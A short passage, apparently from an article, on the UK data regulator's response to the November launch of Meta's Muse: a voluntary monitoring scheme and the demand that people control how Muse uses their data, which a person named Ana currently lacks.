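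When Muse launched in Britain on 24 November, the ICO said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which will let the regulator examine the technology and users' feedback as Muse develops. Before the launch, the ICO had also told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Ana is a member of the wider public, but Muse currently gives her no control, and the ICO did not specify what such a control would look like.
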